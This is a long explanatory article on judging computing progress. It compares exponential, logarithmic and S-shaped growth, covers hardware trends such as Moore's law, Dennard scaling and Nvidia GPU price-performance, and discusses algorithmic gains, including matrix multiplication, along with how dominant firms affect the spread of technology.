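# Exponential or diminishing returns: how to judge progress in computing, and how dominant firms affect its spread

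## What exponential, logarithmic and S-shaped progress mean

Progress in computing is improvement in how much calculation machines can do, what the calculation costs and what people can accomplish with it. Engineers have called it exponential since the 1960s, mostly because of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. In artificial intelligence (AI), people now often describe returns as logarithmic, meaning that each further step of improvement takes several times the money and hardware of the last one. How soon any improvement reaches ordinary users depends partly on the firms that already dominate the market.

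Progress in AI can be both exponential and logarithmic, though people often argue as if only one could be right. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", and also that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. These claims are compatible because the logarithm relates intelligence to resources, while the exponential fall relates cost to time.

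### Change over time

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount each year, so y = a + bt, where t is time. It grows exponentially if it gains the same percentage each year, so y = y₀e^(gt), where y₀ is the starting value, g the growth rate and e about 2.718. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time of ln 2/g, or roughly 0.69/g.

Compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system, is a current example. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. This means g = ln 5 ≈ 1.61, so training compute doubles every 0.43 years, or 5.2 months.

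Logistic growth, the usual S-curve, starts out like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling L. Its formula is y = L/(1 + αe^(−kt)), where k is the growth rate at the start and α sets the starting value. In the table below, all three quantities start at 1. The exponential doubles every year, and the logistic curve begins at the same rate but has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Linear (1 + 10t) | Exponential (2^t) | Logistic (ceiling 1,000) |
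|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 21 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 41 | 16 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 61 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 81 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 101 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 121 | 4,096 | 804 |

The linear quantity stays ahead of the exponential one for more than five years. "Exponential" describes the shape of growth, and using it to mean "fast" causes a lot of confusion. A quantity that grows 1% a year is also exponential, and it takes about 70 years to double.

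### What an input buys

Progress can also be measured against input rather than time, by how much more output results from ten times as much money, compute or research effort. Output y may rise in proportion to input x. It may follow a power law, y = cx^p, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Or it may be logarithmic, y = a + b ln x, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to the output.

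| Input x | Proportional (x) | Power law (x^0.5) | Power law (x^0.05) | Logarithmic (1 + log₁₀ x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.12 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 1.26 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 1.41 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1.58 | 5 |

A power law has diminishing returns if its exponent p is below 1 and increasing returns if p is above 1. Mathematicians rank any power law with a positive exponent above a logarithm because it eventually grows larger, but that may happen only at enormous inputs. The x^0.05 column overtakes the logarithmic one only when the input reaches about 10^30. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) derives the 0.05 exponent from OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, the statistical relations between a language model's error and the resources used to build it, and calculates that halving the error takes about a million times the compute.

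### How both descriptions fit one history

Suppose an input grows exponentially, x = x₀e^(gt), and output depends on its logarithm, y = a + b ln x. Put the input into the output formula:

y = a + b ln(x₀e^(gt)) = (a + b ln x₀) + bgt

The part in brackets is constant and the rest is proportional to time, so output rises in a straight line with slope bg. The second table shows the same thing if its rows are successive years: the input goes up tenfold each year, while the logarithmic column rises by one, from 1 to 5. Over these five years, someone who plots the input sees exponential growth, someone who compares results with spending sees sharply diminishing returns, and someone who looks only at the results sees steady linear progress.

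The slope contains g, so the rate of progress depends on how fast the input grows. Logarithmic returns alone do not stop progress. According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar rises about 49% a year. If developers froze their budgets and relied only on better chips, g would fall from ln 5 to ln 1.49, and output would keep rising at about a quarter of its former speed, other things equal.

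*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) bases its forecast on a similar link. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Using OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, the paper takes the time horizon's growth rate to be proportional to that of research compute. Any two quantities that grow at constant rates will fit such a rule, whether or not one drives the other, so the causal link comes from the paper's theoretical model, not from the match between the trends.

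Actual AI scores come close to a straight line. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number, the leading score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150.0 eleven months later, and to 162.5 ten months after that. Epoch AI's fitted trend is 14 points a year. With compute doubling every 5.2 months, that is about 6 points per doubling.

Not all 6 can be credited to compute, though. The 14-point trend is for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For leading non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Epoch AI gives a trend of only 6 points a year, although frontier training compute was also growing about fivefold a year. Something besides training compute probably accounts for much of the difference.

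The choice of output scale matters just as much as the choice of input. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the work that set out the index's method, found that leading models gained about 0.55 capability units a year, a linear trend. They then compared their capability scores, C, with time horizons and found a fairly close fit (R² = 0.85) to

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

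On this conversion, a gain of 0.55 units a year is a 7.6-fold annual increase in time horizon, or a doubling every four to five months. The same models therefore improve linearly when measured in capability units and exponentially when measured in hours. If C depends on the logarithm of compute, then time horizon, which is exponential in C, follows a power law in compute.

Whether returns appear to be diminishing can depend on how compute is measured. Time horizons have grown 7.6-fold a year, faster than the fivefold growth of physical compute, which looks like increasing returns. But Forethought, using earlier Epoch AI estimates, also counts algorithmic progress, the gain from methods that reach the same result with less compute. Effective compute, which combines the two, grows about 12-fold a year. Time horizons have grown more slowly than that, which looks like diminishing returns.

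Claims about percentages need a scale with a real zero, such as hours, dollars or arithmetic operations. A capability index has no real zero. Ho and colleagues note that adding the same constant to every model's capability and every test's difficulty leaves their fit unchanged. So a score of 150 is not "15% better" than a score of 130, and it is meaningless to ask whether such an index grows by a constant percentage.

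### What a logarithmic axis does

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples rather than equal amounts, as they would on an ordinary axis, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula gives ln y = ln y₀ + gt, which is a straight line with slope g. This is why charts of computing progress with axes marked 1, 10, 100, 1,000 so often show straight lines.

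A straight line shows logarithmic returns when the horizontal axis, rather than the vertical one, is logarithmic. OpenAI's charts for its o1 model plot accuracy on a mathematics contest against compute on a logarithmic scale. The points lie near a straight line, and the caption describes smooth improvement. Forethought points out that the charts show logarithmic returns. If compute were on an ordinary axis, the same points would rise steeply and then bend nearly flat.

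If both axes are logarithmic, a straight line indicates a power law, and its slope is the exponent p. Readers have to calculate the slope from the values on the axes rather than judge it by eye. Plotting software stretches each axis to fill the frame, so a line from corner to corner may represent almost any exponent.

### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

The logistic curve follows the equation y′ = k(1 − y/L)y, where y is the quantity that is growing, y′ is its speed of growth and L is its ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) uses this equation to show why the curve resembles an exponential at first. While y is a small fraction of L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the equation reduces to y′ ≈ ky, which describes exponential growth. The term shrinks as y grows. Growth accelerates until y reaches half of L, the curve's inflection point,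 and then slows.

In year 4 of the first table, the logistic value is 15.8 and the exponential value is 16, a gap of 1.5%. With a ceiling ten times higher, at 10,000, the logistic value that year is 15.98. Few measurements in computing are accurate to 1%, so one could learn a lot about the growth rate from four years of data but almost nothing about the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues also construct a family of curves that grow as perfect exponentials until they reach half their ceiling. For these curves, even unlimited, error-free early data cannot distinguish a low ceiling from a high one.

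AI time horizons are a current example. The evaluation group METR reads their rise since 2019 as exponential, but *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's data and puts the inflection point in the past. That result calls for caution because, according to Sandberg and colleagues, such fits tend to place the inflection point too close to the present. Epoch AI's index, which is a different measure, rose another 6 points between February and June 2026, with no sign of a slowdown.

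Progress can continue even when one technology reaches its limit, because engineers can move to a new one as the old one levels off. A series of S-curves can add up to a long period of exponential growth.

### Invention, availability and diffusion

All of these curves can describe what a technology can do. The number of people who have it is a separate quantity with its own timeline. Invention is the first working version of a method. Availability begins when people outside the laboratory can get a usable product. Diffusion is the spread from there to general use.

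The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make nearly the same distinctions in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), using "innovation" to mean turning a method into products. A review in the law journal Jotwell applies their terms to legal work. Building the next version of a language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion.

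Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI's transformative effects will take decades. That forecast is open to dispute, but the distinction between capability and diffusion does not depend on it. A model may double its time horizon twice in a year when hardly any law firm changes how it works. Diffusion also has a built-in ceiling that capability lacks, because the share of people using a technology cannot exceed 100%. It is normal for capability to grow exponentially while diffusion follows an S-curve.

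### Incumbents and market power

Market power is a firm's ability to hold its price above cost, or to set the terms on which others deal with it, without losing its customers. *Competition And Monopoly*, a 2008 report by the U.S. Department of Justice, gives the example of a dry cleaner. Some customers will pay a little extra to avoid walking another block or two to the next shop, which gives the nearest shop a small amount of market power. The department withdrew the report as policy a year later, but its basic economics is standard.

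Suppose it costs the shop $10 to clean one more coat, and the shop charges $11. Economists measure the margin with the Lerner index, which is price minus marginal cost, divided by price. Here it is 1/11, or about 0.09. If the shop charged $20, the index would be 0.5, and a rival would have good reason to open next door. But if, for example, a lease bars a second cleaner from the street, the shop can keep the high price for years. Lawyers call market power monopoly power when it is both substantial and lasting.

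The index works less well for computing. Software and chips cost a lot to develop but little to copy, so even a firm that barely breaks even may charge far more than its marginal cost. The Department of Justice considers short-run margins a poor test of monopoly power, and adds that a large share of sales may be temporary in fast-changing markets.

Now suppose a much better cleaning machine comes on the market. The existing shop is the incumbent, the firm already established when the new technology arrives. Its market power can either speed up or delay its purchase of the machine. The shop may buy before anyone else could afford to, because it can spread the cost over a steady supply of coats. But it may also wait, because its old machines still earn money and it has no rival nearby.

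### The order of judgement

Judging progress starts with choosing a measure, because the same AI models improve linearly on one scale and exponentially on another. The next step is to measure the inputs behind the results, which is necessary to distinguish a technology that is getting easier to improve from one that people are spending more on. It is worth asking which curve fits, and how far ahead it can be trusted, only when data on both results and inputs are available.

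Diffusion needs a separate estimate, measured from when the technology became available rather than when it was invented. The dominant firm's effect comes last, because claiming that the firm delayed a technology means comparing when it spread with when it would have spread without the firm. The second date can't be observed, so it has to be estimated from the earlier steps, and any error in them will look like an effect of the firm.

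## Measuring progress in hardware

How fast computer hardware improves depends on which property of a chip one measures. Over the past two decades, the arithmetic speed of AI chips has doubled about every year and a half, and the speed at which they read memory has doubled about every three and a half years. The clock speed of ordinary processors has barely increased over the same period. People cite all three as evidence for or against Moore's law, which was originally about the number of components on a chip rather than its speed.

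### Counting components

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chips had been doubling every year, and he predicted that this would continue for ten more years. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling about every two years. At that rate the count grows about 32-fold in a decade, instead of 1,024-fold.

A chip can gain components because they get smaller or because the chip gets bigger, so engineers also track density. *Moore's Law, past and future*, an essay on the physics blog Soft Machines, estimates the smallest area a transistor can occupy from the spacing of the wires and of the gates, the electrodes that switch the current. By this estimate, density doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002 and slightly more slowly until 2009. A new transistor shape then prolonged the trend for about a decade,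 but density has levelled off markedly since 2020.

The names of chip generations, such as "5 nm" and "2 nm", are now mostly marketing. They once tracked the length of the transistor's gate, but stopped doing so when the transistor changed shape. The industry's 2023 roadmap projects one more doubling of density around 2031, from stacking transistors in pairs. After that, it projects more layers but no further shrinking.

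### Dennard scaling and clock speed

Until the mid-2000s, it hardly mattered whether one measured components, speed or energy, because smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Engineers call this relation Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM, who described it with colleagues in 1974. Suppose a designer shrinks every dimension of a transistor by a factor k of about 1.4:

1. Each transistor takes up 1/k² of its old area, so twice as many fit on the chip.
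2. The designer also lowers the voltage V by the factor k, which keeps the electric field inside the transistor the same.
3. The capacitance C, the charge that the transistor has to move per volt, falls by the factor k.
4. The transistor switches k times as fast, so the clock frequency f can rise by 40%.
5. Power per transistor is proportional to CV²f. It becomes (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k², or half of what it was.

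Twice as many transistors, each using half the power, give off the same total heat. Each transistor also switches 1.4 times as fast, so the chip can switch 2.8 times as often for the same electricity. The energy per switch, CV², falls by a factor of k³, which is also about 2.8.

The voltage step failed because transistors leak a little current even when they are off, and this leakage grows exponentially as designers lower the voltage at which the transistors turn on. By the mid-2000s, designers could not cut the voltage much further without wasting too much power. If V stays fixed, power per transistor is (1/k) × 1 × k = 1, so doubling the number of transistors doubles the heat. After three generations, a chip of the same size would give off eight times as much heat. Even if designers stop raising the clock frequency, heat grows by 40% a generation.

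*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) dates the end of Dennard scaling to about 2004. Clock speeds stalled soon afterwards, so progress would seem to have stopped then if clock speed were the only measure.

### Cores, specialised chips and shorter numbers

Chip makers could still add transistors, and they first used them to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Extra cores speed up a program only if its work can be split into parts that run at the same time. Coyle and Hampton show the effect with the SPEC benchmarks, which run real applications and measure both how fast a computer finishes one task and how many tasks it completes in a given time. Single-task scores improved more slowly after about 2005, while many-task scores kept improving at their earlier rate until about 2015.

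They also matched the scores with inflation-adjusted chip prices to calculate price-performance, the computing performance a dollar buys. The table shows their logarithmic rates as annual percentages. CPUs are the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. GPUs, or graphics processing units, do many simple calculations at once, and AI developers now rely on them.

| Period | CPU performance per dollar | Doubling time | GPU performance per dollar | Doubling time |
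|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | +57% a year | 1.5 years | – | – |
| 2005–2015 | +23% a year | 3.4 years | +39% a year (from 2006) | 2.1 years |
| 2015–2022 | +3% a year | 21 years | +21% a year | 3.7 years |

The 3% figure for recent CPUs averages very different results. Performance per dollar still rose about 12% a year for running many tasks at once with whole numbers, but fell about 13% a year for running a single task with floating-point numbers, which can hold fractions. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and similar work, along with supply shocks after 2020, may have raised prices.

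Specialisation has since produced larger gains. An ordinary GPU core performs one multiply-and-add operation per clock cycle. In 2017 Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips, added units called Tensor Cores, each of which performed 64 such operations per cycle on small grids of numbers. Most AI arithmetic takes this form.

The last replacement was lower precision, meaning fewer bits (binary digits) for each number. Halving the bits usually doubles the operations per second and halves the memory each number takes up. Nvidia's GPUs gained 16-bit hardware in 2016, and its latest chips can work with 4-bit numbers. AI models still work surprisingly well with the rounded numbers, but this source of progress is limited because the bits can only be halved twice more, from 4 to 1.

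### Nvidia's datacentre chips, 2007 to 2025

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, a study from the MIT FutureTech research group, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected the specifications of 102 datacentre GPUs that Nvidia released from 2007 to 2025. They fitted an exponential trend to each property to estimate the growth rates and doubling times below.

| Property | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
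|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 62.3% | 1.43 years | 127-fold |
| 32-bit operations per second | 51.4% | 1.67 years | 63-fold |
| 64-bit operations per second (chips with many 64-bit units) | 40.1% | 2.05 years | 29-fold |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 3.29 years | 8-fold |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.41 years | 8-fold |
| Launch price | 14.8% | 5.03 years | 4-fold |
| Rated power | 4.6% | about 15 years | 1.6-fold |

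Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from or write to its memory each second. Arithmetic speed has improved much faster than bandwidth, so the number of 16-bit operations a chip can do for each byte it moves has grown 32.5% a year, or about 17-fold in a decade. Programs that reuse each piece of data many times benefit from the faster arithmetic, but those that constantly need new data spend a growing share of their time waiting for it, a problem engineers call the memory wall.

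The gap between computing performance and memory bandwidth is even wider when measured per dollar. Performance per dollar at 16-bit precision has risen 41% a year, doubling about every two years, while memory bandwidth per dollar has risen 7.8% a year, doubling about every nine. How quickly hardware improves for a buyer can therefore depend on whether computing performance or memory bandwidth limits their programs.

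Energy per operation is the inverse of performance per watt. For the fastest Nvidia chip of each year, 16-bit performance per watt rose 55% a year, so energy per operation fell by about 36% a year. Rated power still rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025, because the number of operations per second grew faster than the energy per operation fell.

Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use 32-bit speeds for the earlier chips in the 16-bit trend. This fairly reflects what a buyer could do with those chips, but it means that part of the trend's 62% comes from a one-time change of number format. The 32-bit trend has a similar jump in 2020, when Tensor Cores started to handle 32-bit numbers in a shortened form.

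The measured rate of progress also depends on which devices and circuits are grouped together. Earlier Epoch AI studies put 16-bit progress at only 36% a year, partly because they covered a wider range of devices and partly because they analysed Tensor Cores separately from ordinary cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the two, since both share limited space on the same chip. Their higher figure is suited to judging what AI developers have been able to use, while the 36% figure is closer to how quickly a given type of circuit improves.

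### Huang's law

Nvidia itself claims much faster progress. Huang's law, named after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the claim that GPU performance for AI grows far faster than Moore's law. In 2024, Nvidia presented a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, or 138% a year, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 of 2016 to 20,000 trillion on the B200 of 2024.

However, the P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers and the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers, a difference that normally accounts for a factor of four. The B200 figure also relies on sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the theoretical speed by skipping zeros but works only if at least two of every four numbers are zero. Together these account for a factor of eight, or three of the ten doublings in Huang's factor of 1,000.

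Without them, the gain is about 130-fold, a doubling every 1.1 years. That is still shorter than the 1.43-year doubling time in the longer record, because the period begins just before Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores and ends just after it started joining two pieces of silicon into one GPU. Del Sozzo and colleagues reject the law as a measure of past progress because it mixes precisions and uses only five chips. They object even more strongly to using it as a forecast, because the number of bits can't keep shrinking.

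### What buyers got for a dollar

Epoch AI estimates the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and divides it by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. This gives bestsellers more weight than rarely sold models, whereas a list of chip releases counts them equally. The series covers 24 chips from 2023 to 2025. It measures performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score.

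On this measure, price-performance rose 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%, and doubled every 1.7 years. The table compares the average for selected quarters, calculated from Epoch AI's spending and performance data, with steady growth of 49% a year. A value of 1 is the performance per dollar of an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at its 2025 price.

| Quarter | Actual | Smooth trend | Share of spending on Blackwell chips |
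|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 (Q1) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0% |
| Late 2023 (Q4) | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0% |
| Mid-2024 (Q2) | 0.98 | 1.17 | 0% |
| Late 2024 (Q4) | 1.29 | 1.43 | 20% |
| Mid-2025 (Q2) | 1.96 | 1.75 | 60% |
| Late 2025 (Q4) | 2.33 | 2.14 | 79% |

Price-performance grew at only 6% a year until mid-2024, then doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The price-performance of an individual chip hardly improves after launch. The H100's rose from 0.80 to 1.00 in nearly three years, entirely because of price cuts and inflation. Progress comes in steps as new products arrive, and the exponential curve is an average of those steps.

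A forecast that extended the 6% from mid-2024 would have given about 1.06 for the end of 2025, less than half the true value. Extending the doubling from mid-2025 would probably have been too optimistic, because price-performance rose by less than 3% in the last quarter of the series. Even the 49% depends somewhat on the method, since using only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year.

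The average seems more reliable when measured over a longer period. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but delivers about 200 times the performance, or 37 times as much per dollar. Performance per dollar therefore also grew by about 49% a year over those nine years.

### Better chips and more chips

The world's total AI computing capacity has grown much faster than 49% a year, but that total also rises when companies buy more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, though growth is slowing. According to its October 2026 figures, the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year (doubling every nine months) since 2024. If additions keep growing at that rate, the total will eventually grow at the same rate. It may already be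 close to that rate, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, updated in November 2026, gives 2.6-fold growth for the latest year.

The sales data behind the price-performance series make it possible to separate the causes, because capacity sold equals spending multiplied by performance per dollar.

| Change | Spending | Performance per dollar | Capacity sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | × 3.1 | × 1.2 | × 3.8 |
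| 2024 to 2025 | × 1.6 | × 1.9 | × 3.1 |

Capacity more than tripled in both 2024 and 2025, but for different reasons. Measured in doublings, nearly all of the growth in 2024 came from bigger budgets, while more than half of the growth in 2025 came from getting more capacity per dollar. A chart of total capacity would not show this difference. The amounts are also uncertain. Epoch AI separately estimates that newly installed capacity, measured in H100 equivalents, grew 2.7-fold in 2025.

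Shipments of Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, show the same split on a smaller scale. The chip company Broadcom shipped 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their combined computing power doubled. The average chip was therefore about 21% more powerful, and the rest of the increase came from shipping more chips.

The distinction matters for forecasts because the two sources have different limits. Soft Machines points out that buying more chips brings only linear returns. A second identical chip costs as much as the first and adds the same amount of capacity. Capacity can still grow exponentially this way, but only as long as budgets and electricity supplies also grow exponentially.

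### Does price-performance grow faster than exponentially?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the stronger claim that the growth rate of computing is itself rising. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy over the twentieth century, from mechanical calculators to microchips. His curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic axis, which means that the doubling time keeps getting shorter.

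*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 blog post, extends the plot with a graphics card from that year and finds the card still on trend. Its fitted curve has a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023, and extending the curve suggests roughly a 1,000-fold improvement by 2030, compared with about tenfold for an ordinary exponential. The post mainly argues that studies of recent chips cover only one technology, which follows an S-curve, whereas the long plot also includes the jumps from each technology to the next.

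The data since then are far below the curve. A doubling time of 0.93 years means growth of about 111% a year, so price-performance should have risen nearly eightfold between early 2023 and late 2025, or more if the doubling time was still shrinking. Epoch AI's series rose only 2.5-fold. Kurzweil's plot follows the best value on the market, while Epoch AI's series averages what people bought, but that difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The doubling from mid-2024 to mid-2025 came close to the predicted pace, but it followed more than a year of near stagnation.

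Earlier records also count against the theory. A former chip designer who commented on the post noted that the best available price-performance took six years from 1997 to improve 100-fold, nine years to do so again, and eleven years the third time, so the doubling time rose from 0.9 years to 1.4 and then 1.7. Grace (2017) tentatively found that the time computing took to become ten times cheaper had risen from about four years to about twelve, although she described the price data as a mess. For 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.46 years. The doubling time since 2023, 1.7 years, is better than that but no better than the 1.6 years that the economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2001, mostly from older processors.

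Part of the upward bend in Kurzweil's plot may come from joining different eras. If mechanical machines improved slowly and electronic ones quickly, the combined curve bends upwards even if growth within each era was only exponential. The recent record gives little reason to forecast faster-than-exponential growth, although some as yet unidentified technology could restore the old trend.

### Common errors in comparing chips

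Mixing precisions is the easiest mistake to make, because a specification sheet may list half a dozen speeds for one chip. In a 2019 analysis that Epoch AI reviewed, GPU performance per dollar doubled every 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic, every 3.0 years for 16-bit, and every 1.8 years for 16-bit with a combined multiply-and-add instruction. Epoch AI distrusted the fastest figure, which rested on nine data points. The table in the faster-than-exponential post understates the speed of a popular Nvidia gaming card. It lists 83 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the speed of the card's general-purpose units, but another commenter pointed out that the card's Tensor Cores can do about 660 trillion, eight times as many.

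Performance per dollar is hard to measure for datacentre chips because they often have no list price and large customers negotiate. Del Sozzo and colleagues excluded about a third of their GPUs from the per-dollar results because they lacked reliable launch prices. Epoch AI estimates what buyers actually paid, but for Google's and Amazon's chips this is the cost of having them made, while Nvidia's prices include its large profit margin. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, though some of that advantage comes from how the prices are counted rather than from better engineering. Inflation matters less, since Epoch AI's 49% only falls to 45% without adjusting for it.

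Peak performance is a theoretical maximum. Nvidia's published speeds assume a boosted clock rate that a chip can hold only briefly before it gets too hot, and real programs also lose time to memory, networking and software. Peak figures can exaggerate progress, but they can also understate it. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that covers memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its peak capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

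## Measuring progress in algorithms

Better hardware makes each operation cheaper, while a better algorithm reaches the same result with fewer operations. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much compute was needed to reach a fixed result in different years. The measured rate depends on the scale of the computation. One set of experiments on language models implies that training efficiency doubled about every 11 months from 2012 to 2023 for the largest models, but only about every two and a half years for very small ones.

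### How the measurement works

AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, is a convenient starting point. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI reported that by 2019 developers could match its accuracy with one forty-fourth of the compute. The rate of progress follows in three steps:

1. The fixed result is AlexNet's accuracy, and efficiency rose 44-fold in seven years.
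2. The gain per year is 44^(1/7) ≈ 1.72, or 72%.
3. The doubling time is 7 × ln 2/ln 44 ≈ 1.28 years, or about 15 months.

A developer who also used ten times AlexNet's physical compute in 2019 had 440 times its effective compute.

Two observations give an average rate but don't show whether progress was steady. If they are close together in time, even the average can be meaningless. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, training efficiency would increase by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

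Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on whose compute one counts. Developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute, but only because someone had already trained the larger model.

### Classical algorithms

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traced the progress of 113 families of algorithms, each made up of the methods for solving one problem, such as sorting a list. About half the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that they changed what people could use computers for. For moderately large problems, between 30% and 43% of the families had improved at least as fast as hardware.

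A better algorithm often changes how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem, so no single figure measures the gain. A simple way of sorting n items takes about n² steps, while a good one takes about n log₂ n. Ignoring constant factors, the better method is about 100 times faster for a thousand items and 50,000 times faster for a million.

### Matrix multiplication, a problem with a known floor

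Multiplying two n-by-n matrices, or tables of numbers, in the ordinary way takes about n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes fewer. When each matrix is cut into four blocks, the ordinary method needs eight block multiplications, while Strassen's needs seven. Repeating his method on smaller and smaller blocks reduces the total to about n^2.81 operations, because log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power that any method can approach.

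| Year | Best known exponent | Ideal saving over n³ at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | 1 |
| 1969 | 2.807 | 6-fold |
| 1990 | 2.376 | 315-fold |
| 2025 | 2.3713 | 327-fold |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 1,000-fold |

The savings ignore constant factors. They rose by only 4% between 1990 and 2025. The method was close to its limit, so this slow growth was not good evidence that the exponent was close to its floor. According to *Matrix Multiplication*, an August 2026 entry in an online list of open problems, even broad generalisations of the 1990 approach could not get the exponent below about 2.3078.

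OpenAI got past that limit in late September 2026 with a bound below 2.258, and lowered the bound to 9/4 on 2 October. It started from the multiplication of polynomials, expressions such as 2 + 3x + x². The October proof showed that the exponent is at most 9/4 but did not construct the algorithm. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, have since supplied explicit ones. Pass packs c + 2 polynomial products into c multiplications of slightly longer polynomials. Repeating the step gives any exponent above

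(3/2) × ln(1 + 3/(c − 1))/ln(1 + 2/c)

As c grows, the logarithms approach 3/c and 2/c, so the expression approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no algorithm can do better, which makes ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, exactly 9/4. It also released a version of the result in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the proof works by contradiction. A faster algorithm would let one compress certain computing networks repeatedly until they were smaller than a separate theorem allows.

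Many researchers had expected the floor to be 2. On that assumption, progress by 2025 had covered 63% of the distance from 3 to 2, but measured against the true floor, it had covered 84%. Researchers rarely know the floor in advance, so estimates of how much improvement remains often rest on a similar guess.

### Why a better exponent may not make a program faster

The exponent describes how the work grows with n, but the running time also depends on the constant factor, such as c in c × n^2.25. Strassen's method uses seven block multiplications instead of eight, but 18 block additions instead of four. Counting only arithmetic, one round of it reduces the number of operations once n is above about 15. On real machines, n must be much larger before the method saves time, because the extra additions also move data to and from memory.

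Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic", meaning that its constants are enormous. If the constant were a billion times that of the ordinary method, the new algorithm would be faster only when n^0.75 exceeded a billion, which means n above 10^12. Such a matrix has 10^24 entries, far more than all the world's computers could store. Someone with a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix therefore cannot get the 1,000-fold saving in the table, and Maier expects no change in practical computing.

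### Early estimates for language models

There is no known minimum amount of compute that a language model needs to reach a given performance, and developers change their methods, data and compute at the same time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried to separate these effects in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), using published results from hundreds of models. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a reduction of roughly 22,000-fold over a decade.

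*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar estimates: a halving time of six months, based on a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one of seven and a half months, based on a study of falling prices. It was natural to read these estimates as evidence of a steady trend, like Moore's law.

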